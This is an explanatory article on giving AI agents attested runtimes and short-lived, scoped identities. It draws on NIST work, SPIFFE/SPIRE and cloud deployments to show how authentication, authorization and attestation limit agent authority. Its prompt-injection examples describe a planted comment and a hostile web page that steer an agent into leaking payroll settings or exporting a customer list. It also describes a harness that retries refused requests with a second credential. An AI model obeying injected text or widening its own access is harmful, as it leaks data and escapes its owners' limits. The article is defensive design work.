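# Attested runtimes and short-lived, scoped identities for AI agents

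## What an agent's identity, authority and runtime are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. To read a file, send a message or change a database, an agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that another system accepts as grounds for allowing a request. Most organizations give agents credentials that were created for another purpose, such as an employee's login or a key that several programs share. These credentials usually allow far more than the agent's task needs, and they stay valid long after the task ends.

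A runtime is the environment in which an agent's program executes, such as a process on a laptop, a container (an isolated package of a program and its files) on a company server, or a sandbox hosted by a cloud provider. Attestation is evidence about the runtime that something other than the agent produces and a verifier checks before anyone grants the agent access. Once the check succeeds, the agent receives its own identity, which is scoped (it carries little authority) and short-lived (it soon expires). Engineers developed most of this machinery for ordinary server software. It suits agents less well because a language model decides what to do next as it works, and text that strangers may have written can influence those decisions.

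### How an agent acts

The model only produces text. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes systems that take in instructions, fetch further context from other resources, process the results, perhaps act, and return a response. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, sends the model the task and a list of tools, which are functions with names and parameters. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request to call it. The harness attaches any credential the outside service requires, runs the call, and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

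Suppose an engineer can read, write and deploy 40 code repositories, and asks an agent to fix one failing test in the repository "billing". The agent has to read the files in billing, edit some of them, run the test and write the change back. If each action on each repository counts as one permission, the engineer holds 3 × 40 = 120 permissions. These form the human grant, which is everything the person behind the agent may do. The task scope is the set of permissions this task needs, which are read billing and write billing.

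If the engineer lends the agent a personal login, the agent's effective authority (what it can actually do) is all 120. It could deploy a half-finished change or overwrite code in a repository unrelated to the test, and the log would record either action under the engineer's name. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, objects to credential sharing mainly because it destroys accountability. The loss is worst in fields such as finance and health records, where an institution must be able to prove who carried out a transaction.

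A shared API key, a string of characters that a program sends with every request to a service, causes different problems. If six agents use the same key, the log doesn't show which of them made a request, and nobody can cancel the key for one agent without cutting off the other five. People also tend to leave such keys in plain text, and NIST lists configuration files, markdown files and logs among the places where they do so. If a key is valid for 90 days, a forgotten copy works for that whole period, which is nearly 13,000 times as long as a ten-minute task.

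*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, reports that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent holders of an identity. The others run agents on shared API keys (45.6%) or on people's credentials. These figures come from an industry survey whose respondents may not be typical, but separate identities would remain in the minority even after a generous correction.

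### Authentication, authorization and attestation

When an agent sends a request, authentication establishes who is calling, authorization determines what the caller may do, and attestation establishes what is running and where. People discussing agent security often conflate the three.

A system can get any one of these right and still fail on another. For example, an agent may have its own verified identity, but if an administrator has given that identity deploy rights on all 40 repositories, authentication works and authorization has failed. In another case, a token permits only reading and writing the billing repository, but a thief copies it from a log. The permissions are correct, but the repository service cannot distinguish the thief from the agent. Or the right agent may hold the right token on a laptop where malware has altered the harness to add an attacker's code to every fix.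 Attestation could detect this if the evidence covers the part that the malware changed.

"Identity" is itself a loose word in this field. Otsuka and colleagues separate four things that it can refer to:

- *Model identity* belongs to the trained weights, which many deployments may share.
- *Agent identity* belongs to a configured deployment: the weights plus standing instructions, tools and credentials.
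- *Workload identity* belongs to one running process, such as the container that started at 10:02 this morning to repair billing. The same configuration may run as thousands of such processes at once.
- *Delegated identity* is the permission to act on a person's or organization's behalf, here the engineer's.

They find most weaknesses in the configured agent, where an attacker can plant instructions, steal credentials or abuse tools without touching the model. Attestation is of limited help because it mostly supports workload identity, which they say "authenticates the container and not the content". Workload identity shows that a known process is connecting, but not what that process will do next.

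### Least privilege and the form of a credential

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program should hold only the access the current work requires. The billing repair requires two of the 120 permissions, and only for as long as the repair takes.

Agents make the rule harder to apply, since nobody knows in advance everything the work will involve. Booth and colleagues ask the public, as an open question, how an organization can establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are not fully predictable at deployment. The billing test, for example, might fail because of a change to a shared library in another repository. The engineer could have granted wider access from the start, which defeats the purpose of limiting it, or can approve each extension as the need comes up. NIST warns against relying too heavily on such approvals. It compares them to an attack in which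 a criminal floods someone with login prompts until the person accepts one. People whose agent constantly requests permission similarly learn to click "allow" without reading.

NIST expects that even tightly limited agents may exploit software flaws or find orphaned credentials that raise their privileges. An agent granted only two permissions can still gain an administrator's access if it can open a file that contains the administrator's key. Least privilege therefore has to cover what the agent can reach in the runtime as well as what it is formally granted.

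A credential's form matters as well as its scope. A bearer credential works for whoever holds it. API keys and most access tokens are of this type, which is why NIST writes that they "do not prove identity". A key-bound credential works only together with a private key that stays in one place. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) is a standard way to bind a token to a key. The token contains a fingerprint of a public key, and the client signs a fresh statement with the matching private key for every request. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint, so a thief who copies the token from a log can't use it without the private key.

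DPoP does not help against an attacker who controls the harness, because the harness can still produce valid signatures. But token theft causes security incidents often enough that on September 15 NIST (2026) finalized separate guidelines on protecting tokens.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. The attacker can type the text to the agent directly (direct injection) or place it in material the agent fetches, such as a web page, an email or a code comment (indirect injection).

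Suppose a stranger comments on the public report of the failing billing test, telling any AI agent to post the deployment settings of the "payroll" repository in the same thread. If the model complies, the harness sends a request with a valid credential from an unmodified runtime, so authentication and attestation both succeed. If the credential is the engineer's login, authorization succeeds too, and the settings leak. A token limited to billing would prevent the agent from reading payroll, but it would not stop the agent from following an instruction to weaken a security check inside billing, because the job requires write access to billing.

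Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It holds authority for one purpose, and an outsider steers it into using that authority for another. The term comes from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

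The compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own license, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. Hardy blamed this rather than the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two sources, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy favored capabilities, which are references that both designate a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without one for the billing file could not have named it as a target.

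An agent with the engineer's login resembles that compiler. Its authority comes from the engineer, but it takes direction from both the engineer and whatever text it reads while working. A token that names one repository and two actions partly resembles Hardy's capability. But each of the compiler's writes had a fixed purpose, so a programmer could attach the proper authority to it. An agent's purposes take shape as it works, so no programmer can do this for each of them in advance.

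### How attestation works

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, set out a common vocabulary for attestation in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The document defines three main roles. The attester produces evidence about its own condition. The verifier appraises that evidence under a policy and issues an attestation result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to give access.

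An attester that reports on itself may seem untrustworthy, so the architecture divides it into a target environment and an attesting environment that measures the target. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code and configuration, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. Layers can build on one another: read-only memory measures the program that starts the computer, that program measures the core of the operating system, and the operating system can measure an application. Each layer measures the next before starting it, and must be unable to alter the record about itself. The bottom layer is a component that is hard to modify, and an outside party such as a manufacturer has to vouch for it.

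In the billing example, with the agent in a container on a company server, a request could pass through the roles as follows.

1. The engineer assigns the task, and the company's scheduler starts the container. The verifier sends a random number, so that nobody can pass off old evidence as new.
2. Software on the host, outside the container, measures the agent's program and configuration. It adds the random number and signs the whole with a key that the agent cannot reach. Host and container together are the attester, and the signed statement is the evidence.
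3. The verifier checks the signature with the help of the manufacturer's statement about which keys are genuine. It compares the measurement with a reference value from the team that built the agent. Both match, and the verifier issues a result: the approved repair agent is running on a managed host.
4. The company's token service is the relying party. It applies its own policy to the result, looks up the task, and issues a key-bound token for reading and writing billing that expires after 15 minutes.
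5. The agent submits its change. The repository service identifies the caller from the token and signature, finds permission to write to billing, and accepts. An attempt to deploy would fail here.

The repository service never receives the measurement. It relies on the token service, which relies on the verifier, which in turn relies on the manufacturer and the build team, so a mistake by any of them affects the repository service. The attester may carry the verifier's result to the relying party, as a traveler carries a passport, or the relying party may send the evidence to the verifier, as an employer orders a background check.

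Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, from trust, which is a choice someone else makes about it. Attestation provides grounds for that choice. They write of verifying that a system is in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and the qualification matters because if the approved version of the repair agent has a flaw, its measurement will still match. They also allow a relying party to refuse systems that cannot produce adequate evidence, or to give them reduced access.

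### Why official bodies took the matter up

NIST published its concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until April 2. Booth and colleagues argue that organizations cannot get the benefits of agents without understanding how identification, authentication and authorization apply to them. They devote much of the paper to questions, including whether the data that identify an agent should last only as long as a task and how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action. They also ask whether organizations should tie agent identities to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries, and how they would enforce this. The project they propose would concentrate on agents inside enterprises and initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources. In a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) put the number of formal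 responses at over 600.

The August post drew on those comments. It covers shared, long-lived and overly broad credentials, as well as agents that run under a person's local account. In it, NIST observes that the infrastructure under an agent greatly affects how others can identify, authenticate and authorize the agent. Booth and three colleagues continued the series on October 27 with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

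NIST holds that agent identity should build on existing identity standards, but Otsuka and colleagues argue that it needs infrastructure designed from first principles. The dispute looks smaller in the details, because Otsuka and colleagues rate workload authentication as ready for production and find the worst gaps where one agent delegates to another across several steps. For a single agent that repairs a single test inside one company, existing standards already supply most of the parts.

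An international exchange on AI safety that Singapore organized in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing agents, with contributions from governments, AI developers and academics. One of them, "traceable identity", is non-binding advice to give agents unique, verifiable identifiers and credentials that have a defined scope, expire, and cannot pass from one agent to another. These measures are meant to let others verify whom they are dealing with, and to make it possible to attribute actions afterwards and step in when an agent malfunctions. The accompanying guidance asks cloud platforms to bind credentials to trusted runtimes, so that a stolen credential is useless elsewhere.

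### Four views of what should decide an agent's authority

People who agree that agents need their own identities disagree about what should determine how much those identities allow. Some start from the runtime and would give a program an identity once a verifier has confirmed what it is and where it runs, as already happens for server software under the open standard SPIFFE. Others start from a person's authority and would give the agent only the part its task needs, for example through token exchange, which trades a broad credential for a narrower one. A stricter position is to reserve sensitive authority for agents with hardware evidence behind them, typically from a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that can prove to a remote party what code it loaded. Those who worry most about prompt injection want a check on every action, because an agent with the right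 identity in a sound runtime may still be carrying out an attacker's instructions.

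## The view that identity should come from where the agent runs

A program that fetches its passwords from a central vault needs a password for the vault. Somebody has to place that first password on the machine, and a thief who finds it can fetch all the others. Encrypting it only creates another key to protect. Engineers who favor workload identity point out that the platform that started the program already has a record of what the program is, which machine it runs on and which account it runs under. If the platform gives those facts to a trusted issuer, the program can receive an identity without holding a secret beforehand. *Solving the bottom turtle*, a book from the project behind the SPIFFE standard, takes its title from the image of a world resting on a stack of turtles, with the bottom turtle standing for the first password.

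*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. It treats an agent as a workload, which its tools and the service that hosts the model have to authenticate as they would any other program. Attestation works like the identity check a person goes through when opening an account. The evidence determines whether the agent gets a credential, what type it is and what it contains.

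The issuer of this kind of identity examines the process from outside and does not rely on the model's output, so an attacker who plants instructions in a code comment cannot use the model to claim another program's identity. A short lifetime also saves administrators much of the work of cancelling credentials, because unused ones soon expire. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents, partly because the keys are hard to replace on a running system.

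Kasselman and colleagues, engineers from AWS, OpenAI and several security companies, wrote a draft for the IETF that combines SPIFFE with OAuth, the common standard for giving programs limited access to a service. The draft proposes no new protocol. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted it as a starting point for a standard and continues it under another name. NIST also names SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0 as suitable mechanisms for agents inside enterprises.

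### How SPIRE issues an identity

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) specifies a format for names, a format for credentials, and a local interface through which a program obtains them. The name, called a SPIFFE ID, has the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`. A trust domain is the set of programs whose credentials come from the same signing authority, such as one company. The credential, called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), is usually either an X.509 certificate, which is key-bound, or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed piece of text that is generally a bearer credential.

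SPIRE is the project's own implementation. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server that signs SVIDs and a smaller program that runs on every node (each physical or virtual machine in the system). The documentation calls the smaller program an "agent", but it involves no language model, so "node daemon" is a clearer name. If the company server in the billing example is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) virtual machine, the process runs as follows.

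1. An administrator writes a registration entry on the SPIRE server. The entry pairs a SPIFFE ID with selectors, which are observable properties that a process must have to receive that ID. It also names a parent, which ties the entry to a particular machine or group of machines.
2. The node daemon starts and proves which machine it is on. This is node attestation. On AWS the daemon sends the SPIRE server an instance identity document, which describes the virtual machine. The server asks AWS whether the document is valid, and can look up further facts such as the machine's tags.
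3. The server issues the daemon an SVID of its own. The daemon uses it to fetch the registration entries that apply to its machine, and the server withholds the rest.
4. For these entries, the daemon sends the server requests for certificates. The server signs them, and the daemon keeps the results in a cache.
5. The company's scheduler starts the repair container at 10:02. The harness opens a local connection called the Workload API and asks for an identity.
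6. The daemon asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, which process is calling. It then collects more facts about that process from the kernel and from the software that manages containers. This is workload attestation.
7. The daemon compares these facts with the selectors on its entries. If they match the entry for the repair agent, it returns the SVID from its cache.

The harness never presents a credential in step 5. According to the certificate company Evertrust, the kernel gives the daemon the caller's process number and user account, so the caller cannot supply them. Renewal needs no human action. According to KubeDojo's training course *Module 4.8*, the daemon replaces certificates before they expire, and the workload does not have to restart. SecureW2's *Workload Identity* says the private keys are created on the host, so they never cross the network, and gives one hour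 as the default certificate lifetime. With that default, a stolen credential works for at most an hour.

Some machines still need a first secret. If no cloud provider or similar platform can confirm a machine's identity, an administrator can give the daemon a join token, a secret that expires as soon as the daemon uses it. The daemon also needs the server's public certificates in advance, or it might send its evidence to an impostor. SPIRE therefore reduces the problem of establishing initial trust, but relies on the cloud provider or whoever installs the daemon for the rest. That seems reasonable, because a cloud provider already controls the customer machines it could impersonate.

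### An identity for the billing agent

Suppose the company runs its containers on Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises containers across many machines. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, divides a cluster of machines into namespaces, and assigns each pod a service account, which is an account for software. The repair agent's SPIFFE ID could then be `spiffe://company.example/ns/code-repair/sa/repair-agent`. The administrator chose the path in this ID, and its security depends on the daemon checking that the required facts match before issuing it.

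| Observed fact | How the entry expresses it | Who reports the fact | A caller this excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine belongs to the company's build cluster | The entry's parent ID | AWS | A container on an unknown machine |
| The pod is in the namespace code-repair | `k8s:ns:code-repair` | Kubernetes on the machine | Another team's program |
| The pod uses the service account repair-agent | `k8s:sa:repair-agent` | Kubernetes on the machine | A log collector in the same namespace |
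| The container image has the approved hash | `k8s:container-image:` followed by the image and its hash | Kubernetes on the machine | An altered build of the repair agent |

Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* confirms that a workload must match every selector on the entry, so an administrator can defeat the scheme by listing too few. If the entry required only the namespace, the log collector would receive the repair agent's identity and could write to the same repositories. Encryption Consulting warns that under loose policies any workload on an attested machine can claim any identity registered there.

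The image hash is the most informative of these selectors and the hardest to maintain. The build team may release a new version of the repair agent every day, and each release requires an update to the entry. Leaving the hash out avoids that work, but then an altered build receives the same SPIFFE ID as the approved one. The hash also covers only what is in the image, so if the harness downloads its standing instructions after it starts, someone could change them without changing the hash.

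### What a valid SVID proves

When the container presents its X.509 SVID, the repository service can verify that the company's SPIRE server signed the certificate, that the certificate has not expired and contains the repair agent's ID, and that the caller can use the matching private key. If the service also trusts the SPIRE server and the machine, it can infer that some process on an attested machine matched every selector on an entry for that ID. A JWT used as a bearer credential supports a weaker conclusion, because the caller does not have to prove that it can use a private key.

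An ordinary SVID doesn't list the selectors behind it, so the repository service cannot distinguish an entry with precise conditions from one that admits a whole namespace. It has to rely on whoever wrote the entry to have been careful. Kasselman and colleagues would allow credentials to carry attestation evidence as an additional attribute, so that a service could apply its own standard.

The proof also depends on the machine. The SPIRE server takes part in node attestation, but the node daemon carries out workload attestation alone, using information from the local kernel. An attacker who controls the kernel can falsify that information and collect every identity registered for that machine, but not those for other machines, because the server never sent the daemon their entries. An instance identity document shows which virtual machine is calling, but not what software it booted. Establishing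 that requires measurements from hardware.

Renewal does not detect prompt injection either. If a malicious comment hijacks the model at 10:05, the namespace, service account and image hash are all unchanged, so the daemon will renew the certificate on schedule. Continuous renewal keeps authorization in line with current operating conditions, as Kasselman and colleagues write, but only with the conditions that the selectors capture. Expiry stops a thief who has copied a credential and no longer has access to the runtime, but it does little against an attacker who is steering the process that will receive the next credential.

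Finally, an SVID need not name the person or the task behind a request, and it grants no permission by itself.

### Deployed versions

AWS chief executive Matt Garman made security a prominent part of the agent strategy he presented at the re:Invent conference on December 1, as Kelly reported in *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026). The launches included identities for agents in AWS Identity and Access Management, the company's permission system. According to KBY Technologies' trade report *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), every agent, and every agent it starts, will have a verifiable identity and its own credentials. AWS says an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". KBY Technologies cautions that an agent running under a broad role still has all of that role's permissions, whatever its identity.

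林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, a Taiwanese news report, gives more of the mechanism, based on AWS's description. The preview uses SPIFFE. An administrator defines identity templates, and AWS compares a template with the actual characteristics of the environment a program runs in, much as SPIRE compares selectors. AWS's token service then issues short-lived credentials. The preview supports three services:

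- Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service, which is AWS's managed version of Kubernetes
- Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, which hosts agents
- Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, which connects agents to tools

A JWT from the preview lasts at most one hour. An X.509 certificate lasts 12 hours by default, and an administrator can set this to between 1 and 12 hours. The authentication service can restrict validity further, to between 15 minutes and 12 hours. It makes sense that the certificate lasts longer than the token, because the certificate requires a private key and the token may not. But by default the certificate lasts 72 times as long as a ten-minute repair, so anyone who wants authority to end with the task needs another way to end it. 林 also reports that a company can manage identities centrally across its AWS accounts, and that resource names include the organization's identifier, which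 helps auditors trace activity.

AWS's earlier service for agents, AgentCore Identity, implements agent identities as workload identities with additional attributes. *Understanding agent identities*, from AWS, explains that AgentCore Runtime and Gateway create an identity automatically when a customer deploys an agent through them. If the agent runs elsewhere, the customer creates the identity by hand. This difference fits the argument for workload identity, because AWS can name an agent without help only when it started the agent itself.

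Google Cloud likewise gives each deployed agent a SPIFFE ID and an X.509 certificate. The ID contains the customer's organization number, the Google service, the project, the location and the resource that hosts the agent. Each certificate is valid for 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically. This lifetime is twice AWS's default, but Google binds the access tokens for its own services to the certificate, which protects the tokens against theft. Developers cannot generate long-lived keys for these identities. Other accounts cannot impersonate them either, although they can impersonate the service accounts that Google's customers used before.

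Google ties an agent's identity to the resource that hosts it rather than to its code. If a team deletes an agent and deploys a replacement with the same name, code and configuration, the replacement gets a new ID and none of the old permissions. This is a safe default, but the old permissions remain in the customer's policies, inactive, until someone removes them. Google also offers a boundary policy that limits which resources an agent can reach, whatever other permissions it has. This policy can serve as an agent ceiling, a limit on what the agent may ever do, whoever it works for.

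Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration that combines SPIFFE with Kagenti, an open-source project for managing agents on Kubernetes. Certificates in the demonstration last one hour. In the main example, a user, Alice, asks the agent summarizer-tech to summarize a document. The request reaches the document service over a connection secured by the certificate of "agent-service", the program that runs the gateway for agents. A separate JWT names summarizer-tech and Alice. The document service verifies both the certificate and the JWT, so someone who steals only the JWT cannot connect, and a compromised gateway cannot forge a JWT for a user who made no request. It could still misuse the genuine tokens that pass through it.

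The demonstration deploys one container image several times under names such as summarizer-hr and summarizer-tech. These names grant no access until an administrator writes a policy for them, so an agent deployed as "summarizer-everything" can read nothing without such a policy. Red Hat presents this work as early, not as a supported product. Kagenti can give an agent its own SPIFFE ID only where the form of deployment allows it.

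Agyn, an open-source platform for running agents, issues identities at a finer grain, binding each running instance to one user and one task (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026). When a user sends a message, the platform looks up the secrets the agent needs, requests an identity from OpenZiti (networking software that does the job SPIRE does in other systems), and creates a pod. The instance receives its own X.509 certificate as it starts, and it sends a signal every ten seconds while it works. By default, the platform stops the pod and deletes the identity after five minutes without activity. A later message in the same conversation starts a new instance with a new identity.

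However, the new instance gets the old one's files because Agyn keeps the workspace on permanent storage. If an attacker planted an instruction in one of those files, the new instance could read it while holding a newly issued certificate. Agyn limits what such an instruction could steal by placing passwords and keys only in the containers that need them, usually the ones that run tools, and keeping them out of the container that drives the model. Benkovich and Valkov support their case by comparing features across five platforms, including their own. They report no attacks on the system or measurements of its performance.

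### When many copies share one identity

Google gives an identity to a deployed agent, Red Hat to a service that may act for several agents, and Agyn to a single instance. The main objection to workload identity concerns this choice of what to identify. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a post from the networking company Solo.io, argues that SPIFFE can work for agents, but not in the way it is usually used on Kubernetes.

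The post uses the example of Istio, which secures connections between services on Kubernetes. When a pod starts under Istio, it exchanges its service account token for a certificate whose SPIFFE ID contains the account's name. Operators often run several identical pods, called replicas, to share the load. A deployment with four replicas has one service account, so all four pods get the same ID.

Suppose one replica of the repair agent is fixing billing for the engineer while another fixes payroll for a colleague. Both present `spiffe://company.example/ns/code-repair/sa/repair-agent`. If the repository service decides by that ID alone, it must let both replicas write to both repositories. An agent that may be assigned to any repository needs read and write access to all 40, or 80 permissions for a task that requires two. The attempt to get payroll's deployment settings through a malicious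 comment would then succeed against the replica working on billing, since the shared identity can read payroll, and the log would show the same name for both replicas.

Ordinary web servers have the same feature, and few people mind. Booth and colleagues ask the public how agents differ from the microservices (small programs that make up a larger application) that engineers built these systems for. Solo.io answers that replicas of a web service are interchangeable because their code determines what they do, whereas an agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, its memory and whatever it has read. In its post, Solo.io imagines four copies of a trading agent, one of which starts buying cryptocurrency at three in the morning. The purchases are within its permissions, and an auditor wants to know which copy made them and why.

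The example is hypothetical, and a more specific identity would answer only half of the auditor's question. A certificate can show which copy bought the currency, but explaining why requires a record of what that copy read and produced. The case for giving the two repairs separate identities is stronger, because sharing one lets an attacker reach more systems and also makes the log harder to read.

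### An identity per instance or a token per task

Solo.io proposes extending the path so that the replicas become `.../repair-agent/instance/001`, `.../instance/002` and so on. SPIFFE allows this, and Agyn's certificates show that a platform can create an identity for every instance and delete it afterwards. The post acknowledges that an administrator cannot write a policy for instance 002 before it exists, and that "002" does not indicate what the instance is for. Some other record has to connect the number with a user and a task, and the repository service, or whoever issues its tokens, has to consult that record.

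This approach also adds operational work. SPIRE needs a registration entry for each identity, with selectors that distinguish one pod from its replicas, and the entry has to reach the right machine before the pod requests its SVID. Red Hat rejects a similar idea, certificates for individual users, because SPIRE manages workloads that are registered when someone deploys them, while users come and go with each login. The same objection applies to agents that run for ten minutes, but less strongly, because the platform that starts an agent could write its entry in the same step, as Agyn does.

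The alternative is to give the agent one stable identity and put the person and the task in a separate token. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier per agent and want it to remain stable for as long as the workload identity exists, because permissions and audit records refer to it. Their access token identifies the agent in one field and the user in another, and they require logs to record both, along with the action, the decision and a transaction identifier. An auditor could use such a log to distinguish the billing repair from the payroll repair even though both agents had the same SPIFFE ID. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* similarly describes the workload identity as a "stable anchor point" that persists while an agent uses different credentials in different environments.

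This arrangement solves the problem of the 80 permissions only if the repository service enforces the token's limits and one replica cannot use another's token. SPIRE's caching makes the second condition harder to meet. The node daemon obtains certificates for its registration entries before any workload requests them, so two replicas that run on the same machine and match the same entry can receive the same certificate and private key. A token bound to that key would work for either replica. If the payroll replica obtained the billing replica's token, the binding would not prevent it from using that token. Giving each instance its own key removes this weakness, which is a reason to combine the two remedies.

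The separate token also needs an agreed format. Kasselman and colleagues put the user in the "sub" (subject) field and the agent in "client_id". Red Hat's demonstration puts the agent in "sub" and the user in a nested "act" field. A service built for one layout could mistake the agent for the user if it received the other, and apply the wrong permissions or none.

DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* sets three conditions for plain workload identity to be enough. Each agent must correspond to exactly one workload, a registry must serve as the authoritative list of agents, and the identity must last for the agent's life. DataRobot concludes that most organizations fail this test and need a further layer, and it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells software for running agents. The conditions are still useful for comparing designs. Google's identities last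 through an agent's life until someone redeploys the agent from scratch. In Agyn, every instance has one certificate, but the identity does not continue from day to day as the conversation and its files do. The repair agent with its shared service account fails the first condition because two workloads use the same account.

For that agent, the company could use the SPIFFE ID to limit what all repair agents can do, so that none ever deploys anything, and give each instance its own key. A token for the task would limit the agent to billing, and the company's token service could check what the engineer is allowed to do before issuing the token.

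## The view that an agent should borrow a person's authority, cut down to the task

An engineer, a trainee and an accountant may all send requests to the same agent. The agent has the same workload identity each time, so that identity alone cannot determine what a particular request may access. Supporters of deriving the agent's authority from the person it serves point out that the organization has already decided what each employee may see and change. If the agent's permissions draw on those decisions, administrators do not have to write a second set of rules for software whose work they can't fully predict. When an employee moves to another team, the agent's access on that employee's behalf changes too, and a person remains accountable for each request.

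AWS expressed this principle in December with the phrase "no more access than the person it's working for". KBY Technologies could not establish from the launch coverage how the new agent identities will relate to customers' existing roles and policies. For many tasks, the person's full access is far too high a limit. In a post on agents that reach its services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, AWS warns that developers' credentials are often broad because companies rely on developers' judgment about what to delete. An agent with the same credentials can make thousands of calls in seconds without that judgment. The view therefore also holds that the borrowed authority should be cut down to the task.

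### When a system forgets who asked

AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a company whose sales and finance staff use one agent to look up customers. Sales staff are allowed to see contracts and pricing, and finance staff are allowed to see invoices and payments, so the agent needs access to both sets of records. If the database checks only the agent's permissions, a salesperson who asks for a customer's invoices will get them. Even without an attack, the agent is then a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority to give people records they are not allowed to see.

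Developers often deal with this by having the agent's code add a filter to each database query. AWS objects that the filter is then the only protection, so a bug or an injected instruction that removes it exposes the whole dataset. AWS instead proposes giving the agent credentials that carry the requester's limits, so that the database rejects any query that exceeds them.

A system can also make the opposite mistake of checking the person's permissions without accounting for the agent, as happens when an agent uses the engineer's login. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes an agent that an attacker's web page has steered into exporting a customer list, which the log records as an employee's ordinary export. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, recommends replacing such impersonation with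 delegation, in which the agent proves what the user has delegated to it and stays identifiable as a separate party.

### Effective authority as an intersection

Both mistakes disappear if a request has to pass every limit at once. Each limit is a set of pairs, and each pair consists of an action and a resource:

effective authority = human grant ∩ agent ceiling ∩ task scope

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, so a pair counts only if it belongs to all three sets.

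The engineer in the billing example can read, write and deploy 40 repositories, which makes 120 pairs of an action and a repository. The company never lets a repair agent deploy, so the agent ceiling contains 80 pairs. Suppose the engineer asks the agent to fix the billing test and ship the fix, and the test uses a library in the repository "shared". The task scope then has four pairs: read, write and deploy for the billing repository, and read for "shared". The agent gets all of these except deploy, which the ceiling excludes.

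| Pair | Human grant | Agent ceiling | Task scope | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read billing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read shared | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Write billing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Deploy billing | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read payroll | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The ceiling blocks the deployment, even though the engineer could deploy billing personally. (A company could lower the ceiling further for agents on laptops.) The task scope blocks access to the payroll settings requested in the malicious comment. The human grant removes nothing here because the engineer has access to everything, but if a trainee who may only read the 40 repositories sent the same request, two pairs would remain, read billing and read shared.

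A union of the person's and the agent's permissions gives very different results. The trainee's 40 pairs and the agent's 80 combine to 80, so the trainee gains write access to every repository by going through the agent. The engineer's union is all 120 pairs, which removes the ban on deployment. A company can create a union by accident. If the harness holds both the engineer's token and its own service account, and retries a refused request with the other credential, the agent can do whatever either one permits, even if the company limited each one carefully.

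To catch such cases, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as the set of operation–resource pairs that it can cause the system to perform at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. The intersection describes only what the company meant to allow, and the token service cannot detect a forgotten administrator key in the workspace through any calculation.

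The formula also assumes that the agent works for one person. South points out that no popular protocol supports an agent that serves several people in a shared channel. If the engineer and the trainee are both present, intersecting their grants leaves only read access, so the agent cannot do the repair. If the agent instead uses the grant of whoever spoke last, it can do the repair, but it may then post something in the channel that the trainee isn't allowed to see.

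### Access on a person's behalf and access of the agent's own

Some agents do work that no particular person requested. An agent that compiles a nightly report on all repositories acts for the company, and if it borrowed one employee's authority, the report would depend on that employee's job. AWS's platform for agents therefore supports three ways to obtain a token for an outside service. With client credentials, the agent signs in as a service account and usually gets broad access, which suits data that belongs to the whole organization. With an authorization code, the user approves access in a browser, so the user must be present. With on-behalf-of exchange, the platform trades proof of the user's earlier login for a token that the outside service accepts, without further action from the user.

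AWS's database example shows how much a system can enforce without trusting the agent's code:

1. A salesperson signs in, and the login service issues a signed token that includes the tag "Sales".
2. The agent platform checks the login before it runs any agent code, and passes the signed token on.
3. The agent presents that token to AWS's Security Token Service (STS). STS checks the signature, expiry, issuer and intended recipient, and returns credentials that carry the same tag and last 15 minutes.
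4. When the agent queries the table, AWS compares the tag with the department at the start of each record's key and refuses records from other departments.

The agent's own role has no access to the table, which avoids the accidental union. A hijacked model cannot change the tag, because it comes from a token that the agent can't forge. The protection would be weaker on a platform where one process serves many people, since a hijacked process could collect the tokens of everyone who used it.

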